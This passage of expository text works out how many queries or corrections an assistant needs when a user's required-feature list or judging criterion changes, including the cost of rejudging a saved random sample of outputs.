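For lists of required features, d is 20, so a person who changes their mind five times may make up to 125 corrections. The machine doesn't need to be told when the changes happen.

If the user announces a small change, the assistant can save questions by starting from its old list. Suppose it already follows the three-feature list, and the user says that exactly one feature has been added or dropped. The assistant asks about a message with just the three old features. "Send" means that one of them was dropped, and the assistant can find out which with two more questions. "Hold" means that one of the other 17 was added, and the assistant can find it with at most five more questions by halving the possibilities each time. It therefore needs at most six answers, while learning a new list from scratch can take 20.

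When the criterion changes, the user can reuse part of a random check. If the machine hasn't changed, its saved outputs are still a fair sample of its behavior, and the user only has to rejudge the ones the new criterion affects. For example, if a new rule concerns automatic replies and these make up 2% of 30,000 saved outputs, the user has to rejudge 600 of them, which takes ten hours at one minute each. A complete test suite may need more work, because a change in the specification can change both the correct outputs and which tests are needed.

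None of these results sets an upper limit on k. A user whose criteria shift with every new batch of outputs may have to keep correcting the machine for as long as they use it, even if each change is small.
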